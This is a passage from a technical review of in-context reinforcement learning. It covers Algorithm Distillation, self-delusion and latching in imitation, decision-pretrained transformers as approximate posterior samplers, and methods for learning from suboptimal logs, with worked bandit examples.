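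Here $\bar R$ is the average return over the history's episodes, $R_{\text{high}}$ and $R_{\text{low}}$ are its highest and lowest returns, and $R_{\max}$ is the maximum return available in the task. $\bar R_D$ is the average size of the drops in return between consecutive episodes, written as a negative number. A history that stays at the maximum throughout has an improvement score of 0.5. One that climbs evenly from zero to the maximum scores 0.75, and one that makes the same climb almost immediately scores close to 1. The measure therefore ranks histories of fast learning above both histories of slow learning and those that show expert performance throughout.

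A program adds the two scores and keeps each history with a probability that rises from 0 for the worst history of a task to 1 for the best. It repeats the draw until the data set reaches its original size, so good histories can appear several times. This filter keeps or drops whole histories, including their early failures, whereas Gato's filter removed single episodes.

In four variants of Dark Room and Key-to-Door, this filtering raised AD's average return by 8.8%, with most of the gain in plain Dark Room (25.1%) and very little in Key-to-Door (1.8%). When Chen, Zhang and colleagues replaced 30% of the PPO histories with logs of agents that acted at random and never improved, filtering raised the return by 27.8% on average and by 90.7% in Dark Room. On eight Meta-World robot tasks, the average gain was 11.7%, with a negligible loss on one task. Each setting was run three times, so some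 of the smaller differences may be due to chance. In Dark Room, scoring histories by improvement alone or almost entirely by stability worked less well than balancing the two.

*Scaling Algorithm Distillation for Continuous Control with Mamba* raises the concern that some source algorithms learn from few steps but suffer sudden collapses in performance, which a model imitating them may learn to reproduce. The paper uses a different source algorithm for each environment to balance speed against stability, but it does not measure how much instability the model inherits.

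### Building in part of the solution

Besides improving the data, one can make AD easier to train by building in a component that the network would otherwise have to learn. An *induction head* is an attention head that looks for an earlier occurrence of the current item in the context and retrieves the item that followed it. Given the sequence "A B … A", it predicts "B". An *n-gram* head does the same for a match of $n$ consecutive items. *N-Gram Induction Heads for In-Context RL* describes a version of AD with this matching built in. When the agent returns to a cell, the head attends to the record of earlier visits, and the network only has to learn how to use it.

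In Key-to-Door, this model came close to optimal play after training on 100 different tasks, while ordinary AD with the same data levelled off well below that. The reported 27-fold reduction in training data compares 7.5 million steps (750 histories of 200 episodes with 50 steps each) with the 204.8 million steps in the 2,048 histories of 2,000 episodes that Laskin and colleagues used. However, a factor of ten comes from the shorter histories, which reflect a different source algorithm, a simple table-based method that learns small grids quickly. The comparison on equal data is therefore better evidence for the effect of the heads themselves.

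The n-gram heads also made good training settings easier to find. In Dark Room, with 60 training goals and 1,000 histories, a random search over settings found a near-optimal n-gram model after a little more than 20 attempts, while ordinary AD needed over 400. Incorrect matches did no noticeable harm. In a three-dimensional version of Dark Room, a model whose matches were shuffled, so that the n-gram layer pointed to the wrong places, scored 0.51, against 0.52 for ordinary AD. This also suggests that the gains come from correct matches rather than from the extra layer itself. The heads did not remove the need for variety in the training data, since neither model generalized with only 10 training goals in Dark Room.

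### In-context ability can fade

Even with suitable data, more training is not always better. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to label images of handwritten characters. Each input contained eight labelled images and a ninth to classify. The context always included examples of the right class, and every class kept the same label throughout training, so the network could either copy the label from the context or store all the labels in its weights. To tell which it did, they gave familiar characters new, random labels, so that only the context could supply the answer.

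In-context learning appeared and then disappeared while the training loss kept falling. An earlier study with the same set-up missed the decline because it stopped at 500,000 training steps, before the ability had peaked. Most of the new runs lasted 50 million steps. Deeper networks were no less likely to lose the ability. Adding more classes slowed the decline more than adding more examples of each class, and a penalty on large weights seemed to prevent it.

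Researchers disagree somewhat about why in-context learning fades. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, found that the final strategy is a hybrid that relies on stored labels but also on the context. It competes with in-context learning but shares some of its circuits, and in-context learning could not emerge quickly without it. They also found a set-up in which in-context learning persists. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) gives a more general account, in which training trades off accuracy against the complexity of the solution. On this account, models memorise when there are few tasks or training is long, and learn a general rule when there are many tasks. The fading also occurs in one-layer networks that never form induction heads, so the loss of these heads cannot fully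 explain it.

None of this evidence comes from RL, and the analogy with AD is imperfect. A character's image is enough to look up a stored label, but the coordinates in Dark Room don't reveal the goal, so an AD model always needs some context. It could still memorise the list of training goals and use the context only to work out which one applies. Such a model would improve over episodes on familiar tasks but fail on new ones. This failure wouldn't show in the training loss, which is a reason to choose among saved versions of a model by their performance on held-out tasks, as Zisman and colleagues did in Key-to-Door and Watermaze.

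## What a perfect predictor of learning histories would do

The AD loss measures only how well a model predicts the source agents' actions, so one can work out what the best possible model would do. Real networks only approximate that model, but it shows which abilities the training objective requires and which must come from somewhere else, such as gaps in the logs.

### The optimum of the loss

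Let $h$ be everything in a log up to some moment, including the current observation. Logs with the same $h$ can continue differently. Suppose that after a certain $h$ the source agents go left 70% of the time and right 30%. A model that gives left a probability of 0.7 has an average loss of about 0.61 at this point. A model that gives left 0.9 has a lower loss when the agent goes left, but a so much higher loss when it goes right that its average is about 0.76. In general, the average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies in the logs.

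Ma and colleagues write these frequencies as a sum over the tasks $M$ that could have produced the log. By Bayes' rule, the ideal model gives action $a$ the probability

$$P^*(a \mid h) = \sum_M P(M \mid h)\, P(a \mid h, M)$$

Here $P(M \mid h)$ is the probability that a log beginning with $h$ comes from task $M$, and $P(a \mid h, M)$ is the probability that the source agent, working on $M$, takes action $a$ next. In Dark Room the sum runs over the 81 possible goal cells. Ma and colleagues interpret the formula to mean that the model first infers the task from the history, then acts as the source algorithm would on that task. They conclude that AD implicitly performs posterior sampling.

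The formula covers only histories that can occur in the training logs. In the interrupted bandit task of Ma and colleagues, an AD model was trained on logs with a 50-step break, and its window was longer than a whole log. After a break of that length, the model made good use of what it had learned before the break. It did much worse after breaks of 100 or 200 steps, which never occurred in training and may also have made the history too long for its window.

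### When the sum collapses

Posterior sampling draws a task from the agent's current beliefs and acts optimally for that task. In the formula for AD, however, $P(a \mid h, M)$ describes what the source agent does, including its mistakes. Given a log from early in the source agent's training, a perfect predictor would therefore predict unskilled actions, even if the log already reveals the task.

There is also a more basic problem with the label. The source algorithm doesn't know the task. If it acts on the log alone, and the model sees the whole log, then the source's action probabilities after $h$ are the same in every task. Call them $\phi(a \mid h)$. The sum becomes

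$$\sum_M P(M \mid h)\, \phi(a \mid h) = \phi(a \mid h) \sum_M P(M \mid h) = \phi(a \mid h)$$

because the probabilities of the tasks add up to 1. The ideal predictor is simply the source algorithm, and beliefs about the task drop out. Ma and colleagues define a source algorithm as a function from histories to action probabilities, which satisfies this condition. Their formula is therefore correct, but with the full history in view it gives no reason to expect posterior sampling.

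In *Transformers as Decision Makers*, Lin, Bai and Mei (2023) prove that a transformer trained to imitate a teacher approximates the teacher's average behaviour given the visible log. The teacher may know more than the log contains, such as the task itself. In AD the teacher knows nothing beyond the log, so the average is just the source algorithm. Their error bound grows with the mismatch between the teacher and the algorithm that collected the logs. In AD these are the same, so this source of error disappears. The proof assumes that the transformer can represent the target.

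For example, after the same 30 pulls and payoffs, UCB makes the same next pull in every bandit, however common that bandit is in the training set. A perfect predictor of UCB has to compute each arm's upper confidence bound but doesn't need the probability of any particular bandit. When Ma and colleagues trained AD on UCB logs from 1,000 bandits, it performed about as well as UCB on 100 new ones, as long as there was no interruption. An ideal AD model trained on Thompson sampling logs would perform posterior sampling, but only because it copied an algorithm that does so.

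Randomness inside the source algorithm doesn't prevent the collapse. An A3C agent, for instance, starts from random weights that never appear in its log. These weights don't depend on the task, and once the log is known, also knowing the task adds no information about them.

*In-context Exploration-Exploitation for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) addresses a bias in a related model that also receives a target return. Training by prediction biases the model's actions towards those of the policy that collected the data. The paper reweights the training examples to cancel this bias.

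### Where task inference comes back

The collapse requires the model to see everything that influenced the source agent. AD's training data usually hide some of it.

One gap comes from the context window. Suppose the window starts midway through a Dark Room history and shows the agent moving two steps right and two up from the centre, without a reward so far. A beginner seldom walks so directly, so the agent probably found the goal in that direction before the window began. If the goal is at (7, 8), the agent will continue upwards, and if it is at (9, 7), it will turn right. In this case $P(a \mid h, M)$ does depend on the task, and a good predictor has to guess the goal from the agent's movements.

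The other gap comes from Laskin and colleagues' use of parallel actors. An actor may head for a cell because another actor found a reward there, even though its own log contains no reward from that cell.

In both cases the agent's actions contain information about the task that the rest of the visible log lacks. Using this information is correct when the model predicts another agent's log, but it becomes a problem when the model chooses the actions itself.

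### An example with two tasks

Consider two equally likely tasks. In task A, arm 1 pays with probability 0.8 and arm 2 with probability 0.2. In task B the rates are swapped. The model pulls arm 1 and gets nothing. The odds of A against B are now

$$\frac{P(A \mid h)}{P(B \mid h)} = \frac{0.5}{0.5} \times \frac{P(\text{pull 1} \mid A)}{P(\text{pull 1} \mid B)} \times \frac{0.2}{0.8}$$

The middle factor depends on the learner that produced the training logs. A learner making its first pull has no information about the task, so it chooses arm 1 equally often in A and B. The factor is therefore 1, the odds are 1 to 4, and the probability of A is 0.2. The model's next choice depends on the source algorithm. Thompson sampling, for example, would switch to arm 2 with probability 0.8.

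If the logs come from experts who always pull the right arm, they never pull arm 1 in task B, so the denominator is 0 and the probability of A is 1. The model keeps pulling arm 1, no matter how often it fails. Since its first pull is equally likely to be either arm, half of its runs stay on the wrong arm for good, and its average payoff is 0.5 per pull, the same as for random play.

The table shows how the probability of A changes if the model keeps pulling arm 1 without ever getting a payoff. It includes experts who sometimes pull the wrong arm by mistake.

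| Source of the training logs | After 1 failure | After 2 failures | After 5 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learners | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.001 |
| Experts who are always right | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Experts who are wrong 10% of the time | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| Experts who are wrong 30% of the time | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.06 |

In the third row, each failed pull of A raises the model's odds that A is the right arm. The failure divides those odds by 4, but the pull itself multiplies them by 9.

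The model makes no prediction error here. An expert who pulled arm 1 and got nothing was in task A and had bad luck. The inference goes wrong only because the model pulled the arm without knowing which task it was in, as an expert would.

### Self-delusion and latching

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues call this error *self-delusion* in *Shaking the foundations* (2021). To correct it, they treat the model's own actions as *interventions*, the term in causal theory for changes imposed from outside. Someone who sets a barometer's needle to "storm" learns nothing about the weather. Likewise, a model that has chosen an action should drop the middle factor from the calculation and update only on the payoff.

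They compared the two calculations on a bandit with five arms. The expert pulled the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. The best arm gave a reward with probability 0.75 and the others with probability 0.25. A predictor that counted its own actions as evidence settled on a wrong arm in two of three 20-pull runs. When it treated them as interventions, it explored more, and 14 of the 15 final pulls across the three runs went to the best arm.

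The corrected predictor weights the expert's action for each task by the probability of that task, judged only from payoffs. Ortega and colleagues point out that this is Thompson sampling. Although that term doesn't fit AD on full histories, it does fit a predictor of experts that handles its own actions correctly. Supervised training can produce such a predictor if an expert who knows the task supplies the right action at each step of the model's own runs. Ortega and colleagues regard the problem as open when the only data is a fixed set of expert logs.

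The same error was already known in self-driving cars, where controllers trained by imitation tended to repeat their last steering or braking command. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) call it *latching* in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*. They studied a five-armed bandit in which the expert sometimes errs and the feedback on each pull is sometimes false. At some error rates, a predictor that treated its own pulls as the expert's matched the expert in the long run, but at others it kept pulling its first arm for 2,000 steps and did no better than chance. The change between these outcomes was abrupt, and success was possible under a wider range of conditions when the expert erred more often.

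The two-task example shows why there is a boundary. Suppose the task is B but the model is nearly certain of A, and let $\varepsilon$ be the expert's error rate. On average, each step changes the logarithm of the odds of A by

$$(1-2\varepsilon)\ln\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon} \;-\; 0.6\,\ln 4$$

The first term comes from the model's own actions and the second from the payoffs. The terms are equal at $\varepsilon = 0.2$. If the expert errs less often than that, the actions outweigh the payoffs and the model can stay on the wrong arm forever. If it errs more often, the payoffs eventually move the model off the wrong arm.

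### Compliant data

The middle factor does no harm when it equals 1 at every step. This requires the probability of each logged action, given the current state and the data so far, to be the same for every task. Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023) call such data *compliant* in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*. Random play and the complete logs of adaptive algorithms such as PPO and Thompson sampling are compliant, but logs in which experts use their knowledge of the task are not.

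Compliance is also the condition for the sum to collapse. A model that predicts complete, compliant logs can safely treat its own actions like the source's, because neither provides evidence about the task beyond what is already in the log.

For models that predict the optimal action, Lee and colleagues prove that it doesn't matter which compliant algorithm generates the training histories, provided the algorithms can produce the same histories. This result doesn't extend to AD, because AD models predict the logged actions themselves. An ideal AD model behaves like the algorithm that produced its training logs, such as UCB or PPO.

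Self-delusion only partly explains why expert distillation failed to explore in Dark Room. The model's context there soon matches no expert log, so the formula for the ideal predictor doesn't apply. In the two-task bandit, however, experts produce runs of failures. The predictor there follows its training distribution perfectly and still fails, so more logs of the same kind wouldn't help.

Noise distillation is a borderline case. Its oracle knows the goal, so the logs aren't compliant, yet models trained on them learn in context. The calculation above suggests that this happens because the actions early in such a log are almost entirely random and reveal almost nothing about the goal, so a predictor has to rely on the rewards. By the time the actions become informative, the log will often contain a reward at the goal.

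Even AD's standard training data are not strictly compliant, because of the cut windows and the shared weights. An AD model that by chance starts with several steps in one direction may therefore raise its estimate that the goal lies that way. In Dark Room the lack of a reward soon corrects this, but in harder tasks the error may be harder to correct. In *Scaling Algorithm Distillation for Continuous Control with Mamba*, models controlling a simulated cheetah that must discover its target speed learned effectively only when the context held the entire thinned-out history. With shorter contexts, the models seemed to attempt a solution at once and then stopped improving. This looks like latching, although the paper doesn't test for it.

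### Why AD can learn faster than its source

If the collapse held exactly, AD would learn at the same speed as its source algorithm. AD learns faster, so the difference must come from gaps in the logs.

Laskin and colleagues attribute most of the model's faster learning, compared with the source algorithm, to the source's parallel actors. By the time one of 100 actors has logged 10 episodes, the shared network has learned from about 1,000. The actor's log contains only its own 10 episodes, but its performance in them improves because of training on everyone's. A model trained on such logs learns to predict a lot of progress after little experience.

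Skipping episodes has the same effect. Laskin and colleagues' single-actor experiment kept every tenth episode, so a context of four episodes spans 31 episodes of the source agent's training. Predicting the next episode in the thinned log means predicting how the agent will play after ten more episodes of learning.

But at test time, the model has only its own experience. It can keep up the faster pace only if that experience contains enough information, and in Key-to-Door it does. A single reward reveals where the key is, and A3C needs many more episodes only because it changes its weights in small steps, the weakness Son and colleagues describe. AD can avoid this delay, but it shouldn't gain much from skipping episodes when the source already makes nearly full use of its evidence, as a good bandit algorithm does.

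One can also leave out too much. With enough actors, or enough skipped episodes, a log would jump from random to expert play without showing how the agent found the goal. It would then resemble an expert's log, with the same risk of self-delusion. This may partly explain why in-context learning became unstable in the robot experiments when the logs were too sparse. The work with Mamba tuned the spacing for each task, keeping every fourth episode for the simplest robot arm and every eighth or tenth for the other tasks. Keeping too many episodes requires more computation and can make the model learn more slowly.

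Son and colleagues found another way to learn faster than the source. Their model also predicts the next observation, the reward and the return for the rest of the episode. For these predictions the sum over tasks doesn't collapse, because the environment's response depends on the task even when the source's action doesn't. A model therefore has to infer the task to predict rewards well. Before each move, the program samples several candidate actions, uses the model to predict their consequences, sometimes several steps ahead, and takes the first action of the most promising sequence. Overall, planning this way outperformed plain AD in Dark Room variants and Meta-World.

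### Why the model does not remain a beginner

Faster logs don't fully explain how an AD model improves beyond beginner-level play. Learning histories contain a lot of bad play. On a new task, the model's context first fills with its own bad play, and the best prediction from that context would seem to be more bad play.

Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, analyse a related problem, in which the model infers the player's competence. In their card game, a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, and any sequence that starts with a heart wins half the time. A model trained on random players and asked for a winner's moves starts with a diamond only a third of the time, because random players who start that way usually play a heart later and lose. Yet after a first diamond, this model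 would play the remaining rounds perfectly. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeatedly retraining a model on its own play removes the problem. AD is not asked for a winner's moves or retrained on its own play, but its predictions also depend on how competent the play in its context looks.

AD avoids getting stuck at poor play, probably because poor play in its training logs is always temporary. At every stage before mastery, the play that follows a window is on average a little better than the play inside it, and mastery is followed by more mastery. A model that reproduces these transitions will gradually improve until it reaches mastery, and then stay there. Luck can speed this up. The source agent's skill is stored in its weights, which one lucky episode changes only slightly. AD's skill depends on its context, so a lucky episode makes the context look like a later stage of training,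 and the model then plays at that level. An unlucky episode can set it back in the same way, but never permanently.

Two other explanations are possible. The network may have learned a shortcut, such as repeating whatever earned a reward in a recent episode, which is easier to represent than A3C's slow progress and works better. Or the program that selects actions may favour the ones the model rates most probable, which would help because competent play is more predictable than wandering. The second explanation has little support, since Laskin and colleagues describe sampling actions from the model's predictions.

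One could test the first by training AD on histories that stop halfway to mastery. A model that only reproduces the transitions in its logs should level off near the performance reached at the end of the logs, while one that returns to rewarded places should keep improving to the optimum. Some of the noise-distillation experiments come close to this test, because even the best logged play in them was flawed. The trained models surpassed that play, but may have done so only by filtering out random errors.

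## Decision-pretrained transformers and posterior sampling

An AD model predicts a learner's next action. The *decision-pretrained transformer* (DPT) of Lee and colleagues instead predicts what an expert who knows the task would do, given data from someone who may not know it. The expert's action depends on the task, so the sum over tasks doesn't simplify as it does for AD. To predict well, the model has to infer from its context which task it is probably in.

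### How DPT learns and acts

A program builds each training example in four steps:

1. It draws a task $\tau$ from the family.
2. It collects a set $D$ of interactions with that task. Each consists of a state, an action, the reward and the next state.
3. It draws a query state $s$, independently of $D$.
4. It labels the query with $a^*$, the optimal action in that state for that task.

In Dark Room, for example, $D$ might be a random walk of 100 steps. If the query state lies below the hidden goal, the label is *up*. The program that supplies the labels has access to the goal, but its actions never enter $D$. In expert distillation (ED), the context included the expert's actions, so a model could infer the goal from the expert's movements instead of from rewards.

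The transformer $M_\theta$ then minimises the usual loss for predicting a label,

$$-\sum_{j}\log M_\theta\left(a^*\mid s, D_j\right)$$

where $D_j$ contains the first $j$ interactions. A single example thus trains the model to answer with little evidence and with a lot. The networks were small, with four layers and an embedding size of 32. Each interaction formed one token, and Lee and colleagues left out information about the tokens' positions, because the order of random interactions doesn't matter.

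After training, the weights stay fixed and the model can be used offline or online. In *offline* use, the context contains a finished set of interactions, and the model takes the most probable action in each state. In *online* use, the context starts empty. The model samples each action from its predicted distribution, and the resulting interactions are added to the context for later episodes.

Sampling is what makes the model explore. The ideal predictor for this loss gives action $a$ the probability

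$$P^*(a\mid s,D)=\sum_\tau P(\tau\mid D)\,\pi^*_\tau(a\mid s)$$

where $\pi^*_\tau$ is the optimal policy for task $\tau$. In the earlier two-task bandit, where the better arm pays with probability 0.8 and the other with 0.2, one failed pull of arm 1 lowers the probability of task A to 0.2. Among all training examples with this context, a fifth therefore carry the label "arm 1" and the rest "arm 2". A model that has learned these frequencies and samples from them tries arm 1 again a fifth of the time, exactly as Thompson sampling would. As evidence accumulates, the labels come to agree and the exploring stops.

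The model explores because it is uncertain about the optimal action it was trained to predict, not because exploration was rewarded or demonstrated. AD's exploration, by contrast, comes from the source algorithm. If the model always took the most probable action online, it could get stuck on a suboptimal action, as a greedy player can.

### Bandits

Lee and colleagues first trained DPT on five-armed bandits whose mean payoffs were drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, with noise added to each payoff. The training contexts contained up to 500 pulls, chosen at random, with some arms pulled more often than others. On new bandits, DPT's regret over 500 pulls was similar to that of UCB and Thompson sampling. It cannot have copied their strategies, because its training contexts contained no adaptive exploration. It also handled noise levels outside its training range and payoffs that could only be 0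 or 1.

In offline use, DPT chose better arms than a rule that picks the arm with the highest average payoff. It also beat the *lower confidence bound* rule (LCB), which subtracts UCB's uncertainty bonus instead of adding it and so avoids arms with little data. A second DPT model, trained on contexts in which the best arm appeared especially often, behaved much like LCB. Presumably it had learned that a frequently pulled arm is probably a good one. That inference is sensible when an expert collected the data, but online it could lead the model to favor an arm just because the model itself had already pulled it often.

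The clearest case of DPT outperforming the algorithm that collected its data comes from *linear bandits*. Each arm has a fixed list of features, and its mean payoff is a weighted sum of them, with weights that change from task to task. A payoff from one arm is therefore evidence about the others. Lee and colleagues used ten arms with two features each, and collected the contexts with a version of Thompson sampling that treats the arms as unrelated. DPT had far lower regret than this algorithm. It nearly matched LinUCB, a variant of UCB that receives the features as input, although DPT had to learn the relations between arms from examples. An ideal AD model trained on the same logs would only have reproduced Thompson sampling. DPT could do better because its training labels give the best arm in every task, which is information that Thompson sampling never had.

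### Finding goals and combining paths

For Dark Room, Lee and colleagues used a 10 × 10 grid with 100-step episodes that start in a corner. They trained on 80 of the 100 goals and tested on the other 20. Given random walks with an average return of 1.1 as context, DPT achieved an average return of 61.5. Perfect play would earn a little over 90, since the average goal is nine steps from the corner. DPT went straight to the goal if the random walk had reached it, so much of the shortfall probably comes from walks that missed it. AD improved less on random data because it had learned to play only somewhat better than its context, while DPT had learned to predict the best action regardless of how good the play in its context was.

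Online, DPT found the goals faster than AD and ended with a higher return than RL². PPO, learning each task from scratch, made little progress in the same 40 episodes. These comparisons are not quite even. AD's window held 100 steps, or one episode, whereas Laskin and colleagues had needed a window of two to four episodes for near-optimal play. DPT's window was just as short, but a single rewarded step gives it all the information it needs. RL² had only four episodes to adapt, the same number it was trained with.

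In a further experiment, Lee and colleagues ran PPO for 1,000 episodes on each of the 80 training tasks, then drew DPT's contexts from these logs and its labels from the trained PPO agents. This version performed about as well as the original DPT and better than AD, which also learned from PPO data. With the same kind of data source, predicting the final policy's action worked better than predicting the learner's next action.

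DPT also adapted to changes other than a new goal. In one variant of Dark Room, the goal stayed in a corner but the actions' effects changed between tasks, so that *left* might move the agent up. From 100 logged steps, the model worked out the right policy for all 20 held-out action mappings. In Miniworld, a three-dimensional room with four coloured boxes, it learned from camera images which box gave the reward, though all four tasks had occurred in training.

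The last experiment tested *stitching*, or combining pieces of recorded paths into a new and better one. Lee and colleagues set up a Dark Room with three possible tasks and trained the model on expert demonstrations of two. At test time the context again contained only paths for those two tasks, and the model put together a route that solved the third. Neither demonstration contained the whole route, but one small layout is limited evidence for a general ability to combine paths.

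### When DPT is exactly posterior sampling

Lee and colleagues prove that DPT can be equivalent to posterior sampling. In any task and with any data $D$, the two then produce every sequence of states and actions with the same probability. The theorem rests on four conditions:

- The model's predictions equal the true frequencies in the training distribution for every query and context.
- The training distribution covers every context and query that can come up in use.
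- The contexts are compliant: no logged action depends on hidden knowledge of the task.
- In tasks with more than one step, the model also receives the states and actions of the current episode so far, and in training it sees optimal actions for the same task in that place.

The last condition changes the method. Suppose an agent is in a corridor with the goal five steps to the left or five to the right, with equal probability, and an episode lasts five steps. An agent using posterior sampling picks one side, walks there and succeeds half the time. The original DPT samples a new action at every step, and its context doesn't change until the episode ends. It therefore moves left or right at random each time and reaches the goal only if all five moves are toward it, which happens about 3% of the time.

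In the amended version, a first step to the right enters the input where training always showed an expert's moves. The model treats this step as evidence that the goal is on the right and keeps going. The same inference causes self-delusion, but here it is useful because it commits the model to one guess for one episode. When the episode ends, its interactions move into $D$, where the outcomes count as evidence but the choice of actions no longer does.

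Bandits have one step per episode, so the theorem covers the original DPT in that setting. The Dark Room experiments used the original method, which Lee and colleagues describe as a convenient approximation.

Guarantees for posterior sampling carry over to an ideal DPT. For tasks with $S$ states, $A$ actions and $H$ steps, the expected regret over $K$ episodes is at most of the order

$$C\,H^{3/2}S\sqrt{AK}$$

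apart from logarithmic factors. Four times as many episodes only double this bound, so the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero. The constant $C$ limits how much more common any task may be in testing than in training. A task that never occurred in training has no guarantee at all.

In linear bandits, the bound grows as $d\sqrt{K}$, where $d$ is the number of features, while the usual bound for Thompson sampling on unrelated arms grows with the square root of the number of arms. With two features and 1,000 arms, these factors are 2 and about 32, ignoring constants.

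The proof also explains why any two compliant sources of contexts lead to the same ideal model if they can produce the same data. Let $q(a_i\mid s_i,D_{i-1})$ be the probability that the data-collecting algorithm takes action $a_i$. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(\tau\mid D)\;\propto\;P(\tau)\prod_i P(r_i,s_i'\mid s_i,a_i,\tau)\;q(a_i\mid s_i,D_{i-1})$$

where $r_i$ is the reward and $s_i'$ the next state. For compliant data, $q$ has the same value in every task and cancels, which leaves only the rewards and transitions as evidence. Finite training weakens this result. When Lee and colleagues paired PPO labels with random contexts, the model did slightly worse in some settings than with PPO contexts.

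### Testing trained models for Bayesian behaviour

Good performance doesn't show that a network meets the theorem's conditions. In *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning a Posterior Sampler?*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) derived two properties that every posterior sampler must have, whatever its prior, and checked trained models for both.

*Sufficient-statistic invariance* means that two contexts with the same relevant totals must lead to the same action probabilities. Suppose an arm gives rewards of 1, 1, 0, 0, 1 in one context and 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 in another. Both contexts contain three successes and two failures, so the belief about the arm must be the same. A network that gave more weight to recent rewards would violate this invariance, because it would estimate a higher value for the arm in the second context.

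The *martingale property* means that beliefs must not drift in a predictable direction. In the two-task bandit, after one failed pull of arm 1, the probability of task A is 0.2. The chance that another pull of arm 1 pays is then $0.2 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.32$. A payoff would raise the probability of A to 0.5, and a failure would lower it to about 0.06. The average over both outcomes is

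$$0.32 \times 0.5 + 0.68 \times 0.059 \approx 0.2$$

which is the current belief. If a forecaster expected to be more confident of A tomorrow on average, the forecaster should already be more confident today. The same holds for a posterior sampler's action probabilities when the future payoffs come from its own predictions.

Chen and colleagues tested whether DPT's action probabilities stay the same when the context changes but each arm's number of pulls and total payoff do not. They either sorted the entries by payoff or replaced an arm's payoffs with their average plus noise that sums to zero. Each test used 5,000 new bandits. DPT failed every test, on bandits with continuous payoffs, with payoffs of 0 or 1, and with linear structure.

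The martingale test requires a model that also predicts payoffs, so Chen and colleagues built two variants of DPT. DPT′ predicts the optimal arm and its payoff. GDPT predicts the next pull and payoff in logs of Thompson sampling. Both failed all the invariance tests. DPT′ also failed every martingale test, and GDPT failed 78 of 80. Yet GDPT's regret on bandits with continuous payoffs closely followed that of Thompson sampling, so similar regret does not prove that a model is doing posterior sampling. The original DPT differed visibly from Thompson sampling in regret as well.

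The rejections, with p-values often below $10^{-300}$, are overwhelming evidence of deviations, but p-values don't measure how large the deviations are. With thousands of samples, a tiny systematic error is enough for a rejection, and hardly any trained network will satisfy an exact equality.

The altered contexts were also unusual. In the tests with continuous payoffs, the replacement noise had nearly twice the standard deviation of the training noise, and 500 pulls would almost never occur in ascending order of payoff by chance. Neither change affects an exact Bayesian calculation, but a network trained on ordinary contexts had no need to learn to ignore them. Sensitivity to order cannot fully explain the failures, because versions of DPT and DPT′ designed to ignore order still failed the replacement tests.

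DPT′'s martingale failures are weaker evidence than GDPT's, because even a perfect DPT′ would fail. Suppose arm 1 is known to give a reward half the time, while arm 2 gives one with probability 0.8 or 0.2, each equally likely. When DPT′ picks arm 2, it treats it as the best arm and so generates a reward with probability 0.8, although the correct forecast for a pull of arm 2 is 0.5. When these optimistic outcomes are fed back into the context as ordinary pulls, they raise the belief that arm 2 is better from 0.5 to 0.59 on average. GDPT doesn't have this problem.

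*What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (2026) describes a simpler setting, in which a transformer was trained to predict flips of coins whose bias was uniformly distributed. After a prompt with 5 ones and 27 zeros, the beliefs about the bias implied by its predictions were close to the exact posterior, a beta distribution with parameters 6 and 28. This model only predicts flips and doesn't choose actions. Together with the bandit results, the finding suggests that training on such data can make a transformer approximate Bayesian inference well on typical inputs, without achieving the exact inference that the theorem assumes. The regret bounds therefore describe an ideal that a trained DPT may or may not approach, and its actual regret has to be measured in experiments.

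### Learning without optimal labels

DPT needs the optimal action for every training query, but for many tasks that action is unknown. Trained PPO agents can supply these labels, but only where RL can already solve each training task. Two other methods instead use ordinary logs from mediocre policies.

The *Decision Importance Transformer* (DIT) of Dong, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning From Suboptimal Historical Data*, copies the logged actions but gives the good ones more weight. The weight depends on the action's *advantage* $A(s,a)$, the return expected after taking action $a$ minus the return the logged policy would expect from that state on average. The loss for each logged action is

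$$-\,e^{A(s,a)/\eta}\,\log M_\theta(a\mid s,D)$$

with a constant $\eta$ that sets how strongly the advantage counts. If the logged policy chose equally often between an action with advantage 1 and one with advantage −1, the weights with $\eta=1$ would shift the model to about 88% and 12%.

The advantages are also unknown, and the logs don't record which episodes belong to the same task. Dong and colleagues therefore train two more transformers to estimate the advantages from the rewards in each log, using patterns common to all the tasks.

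In Dark Room, where the training data had less than 30% of the optimal return, DIT started below DPT and AD but overtook both within 40 episodes. On two families of simulated robot tasks, it beat AD but not always DPT. DPT's optimal labels helped most on the harder family. The same network without the weighting did much worse, so weighted copying clearly helps.

DIT's data were better than their average return suggests. In Dark Room, the logs mixed random moves with moves from an optimal policy that knew the goal, so they contained good actions and the contexts were not compliant. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that DIT needs logs with reasonable rewards and is very unlikely to recover near-optimal play from random behaviour alone.

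Lin, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Data to Strong Policy*, stop copying actions altogether. Their transformer estimates *Q-values*. The Q-value of an action is the total reward to expect from taking it and then acting as well as possible. Since nobody knows these totals, the model learns from a target made partly of its own estimates:

$$y_t = r_t + \max_{a'} Q(x_{t+1},a')$$

Here $r_t$ is the logged reward and $x_{t+1}$ is the whole history up to the next state. The model can learn from the outcome of any logged action, even a poor one, without imitating the action. When deployed, the model picks the action with the highest Q-value.

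When trained on random play in Dark Room, this model earned an average return of 14.5. A version that learned from the logged totals, without the step that assumes the best continuation, earned 9.3, and a version without access to its history earned 0.4. On linear bandits, the original model's performance stayed fairly stable as the share of expert data fell, while a model trained to imitate the logged actions got much worse. The imitation model was not DPT, which would have been trained on optimal labels.

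Estimated Q-values can be far too high for actions that rarely occur in the logs, and taking the maximum favours these overestimates. Lin and colleagues reduced this overestimation but didn't eliminate it. In Dark Key-to-Door with expert data, where rewards are very sparse, their method lost its usual advantage over imitation. Part of their error bound falls only with the fourth root of the number of logs, so halving that part takes sixteen times as many logs. The bound also holds only if the logs include the actions of an optimal policy.

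### Training on self-made contexts

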